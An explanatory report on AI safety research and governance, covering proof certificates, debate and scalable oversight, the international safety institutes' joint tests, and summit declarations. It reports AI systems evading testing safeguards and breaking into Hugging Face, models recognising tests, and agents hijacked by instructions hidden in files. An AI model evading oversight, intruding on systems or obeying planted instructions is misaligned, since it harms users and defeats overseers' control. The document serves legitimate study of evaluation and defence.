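1. **The model** describes how the system behaves. If the tank contains *x* litres and the network adds *u*(*x*), the next level is 0.9*x* + *u*(*x*).
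2. **The specification** states what must never happen, which is that *x* reaches 100.
3. **The certificate** is the reason it can't happen. Draw a line at 80 litres and start the tank at or below it. If the network never adds more than 8 litres from there, the next level is at most 0.9 × 80 + 8 = 80, so the water never crosses the line.
4. **The checker** is a small, trusted program that confirms the network adds no more than 8 litres at any level from 0 to 80.

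This kind of certificate is called a *barrier function*. Real systems are less predictable, so ARIA also funds work on certificates for systems that involve chance. In a simple version, researchers look for a function that gives every state a score of zero or more and every unsafe state a score of at least 1. The score must never rise on average from one step to the next. If the score starts at 0.001, the system has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever reaching an unsafe state.

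Such a function can be extremely hard to find for a power grid but much easier to check, so Ammann wants AI agents to search for it. Nobody has to trust the agents, because a wrong certificate will fail the check.

However, the guarantee applies only to the model. If the drain gets blocked, the real tank can overflow even though the proof is correct. People also have to write the specification, and nobody has a formula for "do no serious harm" in a conversation.

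Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program's code already specifies much of its behaviour precisely. An earlier US military research programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attack by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The main obstacle to verifying larger systems was the effort of writing the proofs, which AI may now reduce. Verifying more software would make it harder for AI systems to attack, but would not show whether a chatbot can be trusted.

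### Judging work that people cannot check

Most of what AI systems produce is harder to verify than a formal proof, which a program can check. Someone who asks a model for a research plan or a large piece of software may lack the time or knowledge to judge the result. Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*.

One approach uses a second AI system to check the first. LawZero, which also received one of the 60 Alignment Project grants, is developing a system called Scientist AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue its own goals as little as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. This doesn't protect against unintentional errors, especially if both components learned the same error from the same data.

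Another approach is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, now UK AISI's chief scientist, proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, when all three worked at OpenAI. To see why it might work, suppose two models carry out the same calculation of about a million steps and get different answers. The judge asks each for its intermediate result at the halfway point. If the results match, the dispute is about the second half, and if they differ, it is about the first. The judge then divides the disputed half the same way. Because 2²⁰ is just over a million, 20 rounds leave only one step, which the judge can check by hand. The method works as long as one of the models is right.

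Most arguments don't divide so neatly. A dishonest model might make an argument so tangled that its honest opponent can't find the flaw, even though it can tell the argument is wrong. Theorists can study when honesty should win, and psychologists can test how easily real judges are fooled. The Alignment Project funds both mathematics and cognitive science.

ARIA has a similar problem. If AI agents write and check the proofs, people mainly need to read the specifications and assumptions, but these could become very long. The programme therefore also pays for software that points people to hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

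### How researchers agree on priorities

In April 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries to draw up a common list of research priorities. They came from universities, government institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and both American and Chinese institutions took part. The organisers circulated a draft, revised it after comments, and published it in May as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

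The list has three areas. The first, building trustworthy systems, covers how to specify what a system should do, design it to do that, and verify the result, much as in the water tank example. The second, assessing risk, involves developing ways to measure what AI systems can do and how much harm they might cause. The third, control after deployment, covers monitoring systems, intervening when they go wrong, and helping society cope.

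The participants were especially interested in problems that rival companies and countries would gain from solving together. A developer can, for example, share a way of preventing accidents without giving away its best product. The three areas are so broad that almost any safety project fits into one of them, which probably made agreement easier. It also means a funder can cite the consensus to support nearly any choice.

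The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit with Yoshua Bengio as chair, summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Its advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the UN, which has since set up its own scientific panel.

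The report does not recommend policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can accept the same account of the evidence. But it does identify what nobody yet knows, which is close to setting research priorities.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 described an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can study it, so governments that act early may choose measures that don't work, while governments that wait may leave people unprotected. The report also warned that good results in pre-release tests often fail to predict how a system behaves in use, and that models had become better at recognising when they were being tested. Safeguards had improved, but attackers could still get past them, and there was little evidence of how well many of them work in practice. The report therefore favoured several layers of protection.

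### The arguments over public funding

Public funding makes most sense for questions that companies neglect. A developer has good reason to study failures in the product it sells today, but less reason to pay for mathematics that might help all its competitors in ten years. The 800 applications suggest that many researchers would do this work if they were paid, although not all of it would necessarily be good.

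Companies fund some alignment research, and ARIA dropped its machine-learning plan because it expected that work to happen anyway. A public funder should therefore consider whether somebody else would soon pay for the same research. The UK's Challenge Fund rightly asks applicants to propose work that would not happen without its money, though applicants have an obvious incentive to say their work qualifies.

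Supporters also value independence, since an academic with a public grant can publish results that a company would rather keep quiet. Company money weakens this argument. AI developers contribute to the Alignment Project, and its advisers include a scientist at Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Bengio is also an adviser, and his own organisation received a grant. The institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, so advisers did not necessarily decide who got the money.

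How much company funding matters depends on the research. It seems fairly harmless for a theorem about debate, which doesn't favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but it would be a much more serious problem in a study of whether OpenAI's latest model is dangerous.

Critics can also say that the sums are too small. Irving himself said when the project started that alignment research was not moving fast enough to keep up with AI. A grant of £450,000 might pay for two or three researchers for two years. That can be plenty for theory, which mainly needs people, and the project also offers computing credits for experiments. A grant that size is not enough to build a competitive AI system on new principles. LawZero's funding is closer to what that would take, but putting so much money into one design is riskier than making 60 small grants.

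The hardest objection is that some safety research also makes AI more powerful. One Alignment Project grant supports Stanford's work on a new training method that should behave more predictably. The researchers will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. ARIA will give away its proof tools, and Dalrymple said frontier companies could use them to train models that reason better. He called this a "win-win" because better models would make the tools more useful for safety.

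His argument is fairly convincing for proofs. A model that gets better at proving software correct helps defenders directly, and companies were already improving formal reasoning without ARIA. It is less convincing for general training methods, which a developer could use to make a model more capable without making it safer.

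## How does the international network work, and what have its joint tests found?

The Network is a forum where government testers compare their methods and sometimes test the same models together. It grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent, which governments issued at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Ten members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. A member doesn't need a body called an AI safety institute. Australia joined a year before it announced one, and it drew on expertise from five outside research groups for the Network's second joint test, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

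The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists four priorities. Members would advance research on the risks and abilities of advanced AI, work towards common best practices for testing, develop shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and share information and tools with countries at every level of development. The wording is cautious, since members only "plan" to do this and each commitment includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

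The Network therefore can't make a member run a test or share a result, and it issues no rules for developers. This has probably helped it survive. The US centre's job includes opposing burdensome foreign regulation, so it and the EU could hardly agree on rules, but they can still agree on testing methods, such as how to score a maths test.

The US was the Network's first chair, as DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reported, and the UK is the coordinator for 2026. Members tend to meet alongside events that specialists already attend. In December 2025 they met in San Diego alongside a large machine-learning conference and agreed on the Network's new name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. In July 2026 they met in Seoul, again alongside a conference.

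### Three joint tests

The Network has published three joint testing exercises, the last of which had two separate strands.

| Exercise | Models | What the models had to do | Who ran them | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Solve maths problems, answer questions about a text, and answer questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore | Software |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Respond to harmful requests in 10 languages | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | One AI model and people |
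| Agents, fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Two, unnamed | Carry out 156 tasks with simulated tools, in 9 languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two AI models and people |
| Agents, cyber, July 2025 | Two, unnamed | Solve 119 hacking challenges | UK, EU, Australia | Software |

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied what each member did in these exercises and found no later ones. So the Network published three joint tests within about eight months and none in the next sixteen.

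The exercises were mainly about methods. The pilot used an open model on tests the institutes knew were too easy for it. The institutes named the two models in the multilingual exercise but didn't say which one got which score, and they didn't name the models in the exercise on agents. The results are useful to other testers, but a customer choosing between models can learn little from them.

### One maths test, three scores

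The pilot gives the clearest example of institutes getting different results from the same test. The US, British and Singaporean institutes all gave Llama 3.1 a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. Each first showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the US institute got a score of 96.4%, the UK institute 94.8% and Singapore's 89.9%. If the institutes used the full test set of 1,319 questions, the US and Singapore scores differed by about 86 correct answers.

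The three teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. One was how the software picked the final answer out of the model's reasoning. For example, a program that expects a bare number may reject a correct answer such as "so she pays $18 in all". The other was the limit on output length, which cuts the model off before it reaches an answer if it is too low. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

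Working alone, Singapore would have had little reason to look for a mistake, because 89.9% is a believable score. The error was found because two other institutes had run the same test and all three were willing to share their code. This is probably the best argument for the Network, and it is even stronger for complicated tests, where errors can occur in more places and are easier to miss.

The institutes' scores on a second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, differed because they prompted the model differently. The benchmark consists of questions about passages of text, including some questions that the passages don't answer. The UK institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and got 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US institute asked the model to reason step by step, spent more time improving its instructions, and got 82.7.

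These are *F1 scores*, which combine precision (*P*), the share of the model's answer that is correct, and recall (*R*), the share of the correct answer that the model gave:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

On SQuAD, the software usually calculates this by counting words. Suppose the correct answer is "Paris" and the model writes "It is Paris". Recall is 1, but precision is only a third, so the answer scores 0.5. A model can therefore lose marks for extra words even when every answer is correct, and strict instructions can recover those marks.

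None of the three SQuAD scores is wrong. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what it does with little help. But anyone who compared an American score for one model with a British score for another could easily misjudge which model is better at reading comprehension.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which had multilingual and cybersecurity strands. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual strand in full. Nine of the Network's ten members contributed to that strand, all except the US. They started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaking*, which here meant attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. They translated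 these into nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili, which produced more than 6,000 translated prompts.

A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who spoke the language then checked its judgments and overruled any they disagreed with.

On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

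The judge model was less reliable than these averages suggest. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. They disagreed most often when an answer began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge rated it safe because of the warning.

Japan's institute reported that people judged 81 of one model's 400 answers to a set of Japanese prompts unacceptable. The judge caught 41 of these. Relying on the judge alone would have put the share of acceptable answers at about 90%, compared with about 80% according to people. For the other model, the judge caught only 11 of the 30 unacceptable answers.

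The judge missed half or more of the unsafe answers, and those mistakes matter most if its purpose is to find such answers. The Japanese team thought it showed promise as a screening tool because it never rejected an answer that people had accepted, but that seems too generous. The true disagreement between the judge and the human graders may also be larger than measured, because the Japanese team's graders could see the judge's verdict while they worked.

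Human graders weren't perfectly consistent either. In one case, the English and French versions of an answer had similar content, but only the French grader thought it gave usable instructions for disabling copyright protection. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they reread an answer. Vij and colleagues nevertheless attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

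Translation added a further problem, because a prompt that is a valid test in one country may not be one in another. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a request to copy it was no longer a request to break the law. The models also often replied in a different language from the prompt. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin, so its "Cantonese" safety score mostly measures how it behaves when it answers Cantonese prompts in other languages.

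### Agents, fraud and leaks

The third exercise tested *agents*, models that can use tools and carry out a task in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest the members had run. Every member except the US took part.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as using a stolen identity. Others were harmless but tested for agent hijacking, for example by hiding an instruction in a file to send private data or money to a stranger. The rest were ordinary jobs that carried a risk, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data could go missing.

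The agents behaved safely much less often than the models had in conversation. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is big enough to suggest that agents are harder to make safe.

An agent could fail by doing something dangerous, refusing a harmless task, or being unable to work the tools. About 30% of the harmless English tasks failed for technical reasons. A single overall pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence. France's institute recommended reporting each kind of task separately, which would fix much of this problem.

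An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. The smaller model did better in Farsi than in English on tasks about sensitive information. Canada's institute looked more closely and concluded that the agents were worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, rather than more alert to them. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. A high pass rate in a less common language may therefore not mean that an agent is safe.

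The number of tasks was also small, and each agent attempted each task only once per language. The larger model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a difference of 15 tasks. The tasks differed slightly between languages, too. When Singapore translated Kenya's fraud tasks into Hindi, it replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with the Indian service Airtel Money, which made the Hindi test more realistic.

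Judging agents was harder than judging conversations. One judge model disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than people.

### Agents and hacking challenges

The UK led the cyber strand, which looked at how much a tester's choices affect the result. Two models attempted 40 professional-level challenges from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode, with ten attempts at each. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

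The choice of benchmark mattered most. The better model, which Seah and colleagues call Model E, succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on Intercode but only about a tenth on Cybench. Taking away one tool usually made little difference, because the agents found another way to run the same commands. Changing the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, made Model E worse at high values but barely affected Model F. (The summary of key findings has the two models the wrong way round.)

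Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, and neither model gained much after the first million. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and Claude Mythos Preview was later found to be still making progress near 100 million tokens. The advice to check where extra tokens stop helping before choosing a limit still applies.

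The institutes also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, and this mistake caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, but a tester who looked only at the scores would have blamed the model for all of them.

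The members did very different amounts of this work. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. They found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises, although Kenya wrote new fraud tasks and both countries did translation and grading. The records don't show whether the two countries chose this role.

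### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions. The US took part in this even though it had missed the exercise on agents, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the list at home. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives the eight points, which are roughly as follows:

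- Decide what an evaluation is for before running it.
- Describe the method well enough for others to repeat it.
- Choose between measuring a model's best performance and its ordinary performance, and set up the test to match.
- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
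- State the uncertainty, and make the test resemble real use.
- Take different languages and cultures into account.

Few scientists would object to any of this, but the joint tests show why the members thought it worth writing down. For example, reading transcripts uncovered the faults in the maths and hacking tests, and Singapore's first maths score would have misled people even though nobody intended it to.

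Members hadn't settled whether every evaluation needs an account of how the ability it measures could lead to harm, or what to test first when money and staff are short. They also disagreed about how flexible a standard report template should be. They didn't yet know the best way to test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone. They hadn't decided how much to publish when a detailed method might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

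Several members have since proposed answers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute advised testers to first ask which results would change a decision, and to run quick tests before expensive ones. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for details such as jailbreak methods and sensitive data on cyber-attacks or weapons.

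### The first best practice document

The Network completed its first best practice document around the time of the Seoul meeting. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) dates it to 24 July. The document is voluntary guidance for *third-party evaluators*, organisations that test AI models for governments and businesses. It builds on guidance from NIST and covers tests that software or another model can grade automatically.

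To make results comparable, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators always grade answers in the same way. Whether they should also give every model the same prompts and settings depends on their goal. Identical prompts are best for comparing how models respond to that prompt, but testers may need to tailor prompts to each model to elicit its best performance. By this standard, the way Singapore's software read the maths answers was a mistake, while the three different approaches to SQuAD were legitimate because the institutes reported them.

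The members also advise evaluators to compare an automatic grader with human judgement on a representative sample before trusting it. The Japanese results illustrate the risk of skipping this check. They warn that automatic grading may tempt testers to measure what is easy to score automatically, which may not be what they most need to know.

The document has a narrow scope and doesn't cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of uplift, or tests of how a model tends to behave. These evaluations matter most for deciding whether a new frontier model is dangerous, and they include most of UK AISI's best-known work. The members left them out because new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, which is a fair reason for that audience. The members plan to cover agents next.

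A more serious omission is guidance on how to interpret results. Two institutes can follow the document exactly, get the same score, and still disagree about whether that score is worrying. Shared approaches to interpretation were among the Network's four priorities in 2024, so it still has much to do here. This will probably also be the hardest part of its mission, because a common interpretation would put pressure on members to respond in the same way.

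### Working in pairs

Members also work together in smaller groups, which can go into more depth. In December 2024, the US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and gave the company their findings, as NIST reported. None of the Network's three exercises involved an unreleased model. Developers are presumably more willing to share an unreleased model with two institutes they already know than with ten.

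Singapore and South Korea followed up on a finding from the exercise on agents, that agents mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes their joint test of agents on 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee's accounts. The large group found the problem and a pair studied it properly, which seems a sensible division of labour.

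The agreement that the UK and Canada announced on 13 October 2026 goes further, because it brings in intelligence partners. It renews a partnership between the two institutes from May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will cooperate in three areas:

1. **Standards.** They will work on compatible AI security standards, so that each country can recognise the other's good practice.
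2. **Information.** They will share more about AI security, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which have shared intelligence for decades.
3. **Technical work.** They will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, on new risks and on testing methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

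The governments have promised only to "explore" joint work on evaluation, and they announced no budget, dates or number of tests. The secure channel is the change that could matter most in the near term.

### Scientific network or security partners?

A secure channel lets institutes share what they can't publish. Suppose UK AISI finds a way past the safeguards of a model that Canadian hospitals use. A public report would have to leave out the method, so Canada couldn't use the report to check its own systems. Through a secure channel, the UK could send the method to people who already have clearance and rules for handling secrets. They may also know which groups are likely to try the attack, which a scientific institute usually doesn't.

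The arrangement also suits the threats governments now worry about most. In June 2026 the Five Eyes' cybersecurity partnership called on organisations to act on fast-changing cyber risks from AI. Such a warning is more credible if the agencies issuing it have seen the test results.

But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone can read how three institutes got different scores on the same maths test, and learn from it. If two governments test a model in secret, they can check each other's work, but outside researchers and a developer who disputes the result can't. This matters more if a government uses a secret finding to justify restricting a model. Intelligence agencies may also have a reason to keep a flaw secret, because they could exploit it.

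Six of the Network's ten members are outside the Five Eyes: the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Singapore ran much of the Network's testing, and Japan supplied the most revealing evidence about the judge model. If the most important findings move to a channel these countries can't use, they will have less reason to assign staff to joint tests. The Five Eyes would also be somewhat less able to notice when a safeguard works in English but fails in Korean. Canada can cover some languages through its immigrant communities, as it did with Cantonese and Farsi, but it can't replace testers who live where people use the model.

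The UK and Canada are still in the Network, and their agreement doesn't require them to keep ordinary test results secret. Using both routes makes sense if dangerous details go through the secure channel while methods, scores and known errors stay public. Canada's institute recommended a similar approach in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of the Network's series on good practice. This separation will be hard to maintain because the two governments haven't announced who decides what is sensitive, and an official who is unsure will usually find it safer to keep a result secret than to publish it.

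## How have international declarations defined the AI safety problem?

Governments have jointly described the risks of AI mostly in declarations, none of which is legally binding. Four came from the international AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In autumn 2026, groups of governments issued three more: the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a "Paris call" organised by France, and a US-led declaration on supply chains.

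### Entman's four questions

In 1993 the communication scholar Robert Entman wrote that to frame an issue is to select some parts of reality and make them more prominent. A full frame defines a problem, names a cause, makes a moral judgement and proposes a remedy, though Entman noted that a text need not do all four. For example, one newspaper might blame deaths at a junction on reckless drivers and call for more police, while another blames the layout and calls for engineers, and every fact in both articles could be true. Entman added that omissions also shape a frame.

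The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines the AI safety problem as "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories attributed this harm to deliberate misuse and to systems that don't do what people intend. They considered both hard to predict because nobody fully understood what the models could do. They gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Their remedies were shared research, safety testing and national policies based on risk.

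The table compares all seven texts on the same questions. Some of the causes it lists are inferences, because diplomats often agree on a problem and a remedy without saying who or what is to blame.

| Text | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Serious, even catastrophic, harm from frontier models | Misuse, loss of control, poorly understood abilities | Developers of powerful systems have a special responsibility | Shared research, safety testing, national policies |
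| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | A broad range of risks, and unequal access to benefits | Unprecedented advances in AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity belong together | Compatible rules, safety institutes, cooperation |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Unequal access, concentrated markets, environmental cost | Rapid development led by a few companies | AI should be open, inclusive and ethical | Global dialogue, monitoring of energy use |
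| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | People missing out on AI's benefits | Unequal access to AI resources and skills | All humanity should share the benefits | Voluntary cooperation under seven headings |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | AI systems getting past safeguards and into real systems | Development that may outpace risk management | Humans must stay in control | Testing before release, incident reports, perhaps a new institution |
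| Paris call, November 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | Rapid progress, unclear responsibilities | Everyone involved is responsible according to their role | Independent assessment, shared warnings, ways to shut models down |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Theft, smuggling and disrupted supplies | Economic coercion, unfair trade practices | Competition should be fair | Joint protection of technology and infrastructure |

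### From catastrophe to impact

International declarations have covered more than catastrophic risk from the start. The Bletchley Declaration began with the benefits of AI, then listed human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, which it called "critically important", and only then turned to frontier models. Hosts of later summits could therefore change the emphasis without contradicting anything their governments had signed.

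In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU broadened the focus beyond safety, describing safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". Their declaration devoted one sentence to frontier developers. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a separate statement that described the dangers more precisely than the Bletchley text. They wrote that a model could pose a severe risk if it gave non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes both documents.

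The change was much clearer in Paris in February 2025. The hosts called the meeting the "AI Action Summit", and the signatories agreed to its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which covers only civil uses of AI. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reported that they wanted to avoid a concentrated market and make AI more accessible. The summit also launched an observatory, led by the International Energy Agency, to track how much energy AI uses. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added little to them. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) later grouped Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as summits that put significant emphasis on frontier risks. That description may fit some of the discussions in Paris, but it is hard to reconcile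 with the statement.

Neither the US nor the UK signed the statement. US Vice President J.D. Vance warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. The wording was nearly final by the time the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU member states had the text three days earlier.

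A year later, the New Delhi summit moved further from catastrophic risk. It was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its declaration opens with a Sanskrit phrase meaning welfare and happiness for all, and the participants wrote that AI best fulfils its promise when humanity shares the benefits (AI Impact Summit, 2026). They organised their cooperation under seven headings, or "chakras". One covers secure and trusted systems, and others cover economic growth, science and wider access to AI resources (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*).

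This time the US, the UK and China all endorsed the text. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) described its principles as voluntary, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) mentioned respect for national sovereignty, which probably made the text easier for the US to accept. The UK's endorsement is harder to explain if it rejected the Paris statement a year earlier for lacking practical clarity, because both texts were broad and voluntary.

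Much of the change came from the choice of hosts. India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own, and both France and India wanted a broad agenda. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warned in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written just before the Paris summit, that the summits' focus might drift and that later hosts might know less about advanced AI safety than the early ones did. They noted that a clear scope had helped the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. But they acknowledged that a summit only about the safety of advanced AI could seem too negative and neglect the technology's opportunities.

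Their solution was to run two tracks. One is on governing the most advanced systems, mainly for the countries and companies that build them, and the other is on the public benefits of AI and is open to many more countries. This is a sensible compromise, although countries without a leading AI company might reasonably object that the risks would affect them too.

### The return to control

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland's President, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is only about a page long. The leaders asked for three things:

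- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross "capability thresholds".

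At Bletchley, governments had written about the "potential" for harm. In 2026 they wrote, "Recently we have seen capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards", and added that such systems had exploited vulnerabilities and got into real computer systems without permission. Their concern about controlling AI was now a response to events rather than a prediction, which makes the case for action stronger. The leaders wrote of "serious risks to safety and security" but did not return to the word "catastrophic".

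The leaders named no company or incident, but InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) took the passage as a reference to the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI code. Diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius* reported that OpenAI models still in testing had broken into the platform in July, and that Anthropic and Google had reported incidents of their own. The leaders also cited warnings from scientists and executives. Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that concerns from people at AI companies had prompted the initiative, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

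The organisers chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown. Stubb said he and Støre were not doom-mongers, but that he worried about AI-assisted biological weapons, cyber-attacks by AI agents and lethal autonomous systems. The Call is separate from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to governments backed by more than 300 prominent figures at the General Assembly a year earlier.

The 22 signatories of the Call for Control came from 20 countries, since two were from Finland and one was the President of the European Commission. InfoCom's headline mistakenly credited the Call to 22 countries. Only ten of the 28 countries at Bletchley had a signatory at its launch. The return to control therefore comes from a medium-sized coalition, which most of the governments that endorsed the New Delhi text have not joined.

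Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) also welcomed it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, but said the situation urgently required practical solutions. Matthias Spielkamp of the German group AlgorithmWatch objected to the framing, arguing in Cash's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He said a global agreement would take years, but governments could already hold developers liable by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking.

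Spielkamp has a point, since the leaders describe AI systems circumventing safeguards without mentioning any company. But a company can be careless in letting an agent reach the internet, and its engineers may still not know how to make the agent reliably stay within its limits. The threat of a fine would discourage carelessness, but the engineers would still have to solve the technical problem.

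### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, for a meeting that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety. The meeting continued contacts between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Those contacts came before the July attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't be the only reason for the renewed interest in control.

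The commitments are more detailed than those in September. Governments, developers and researchers agreed to build a common framework for assessing risk, drawing on the Network's work. The assessments will focus particularly on cyber-attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository.

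Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, to give qualified outsiders access, and to have ways to interrupt a model. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and planned confidential channels for whistleblowers.

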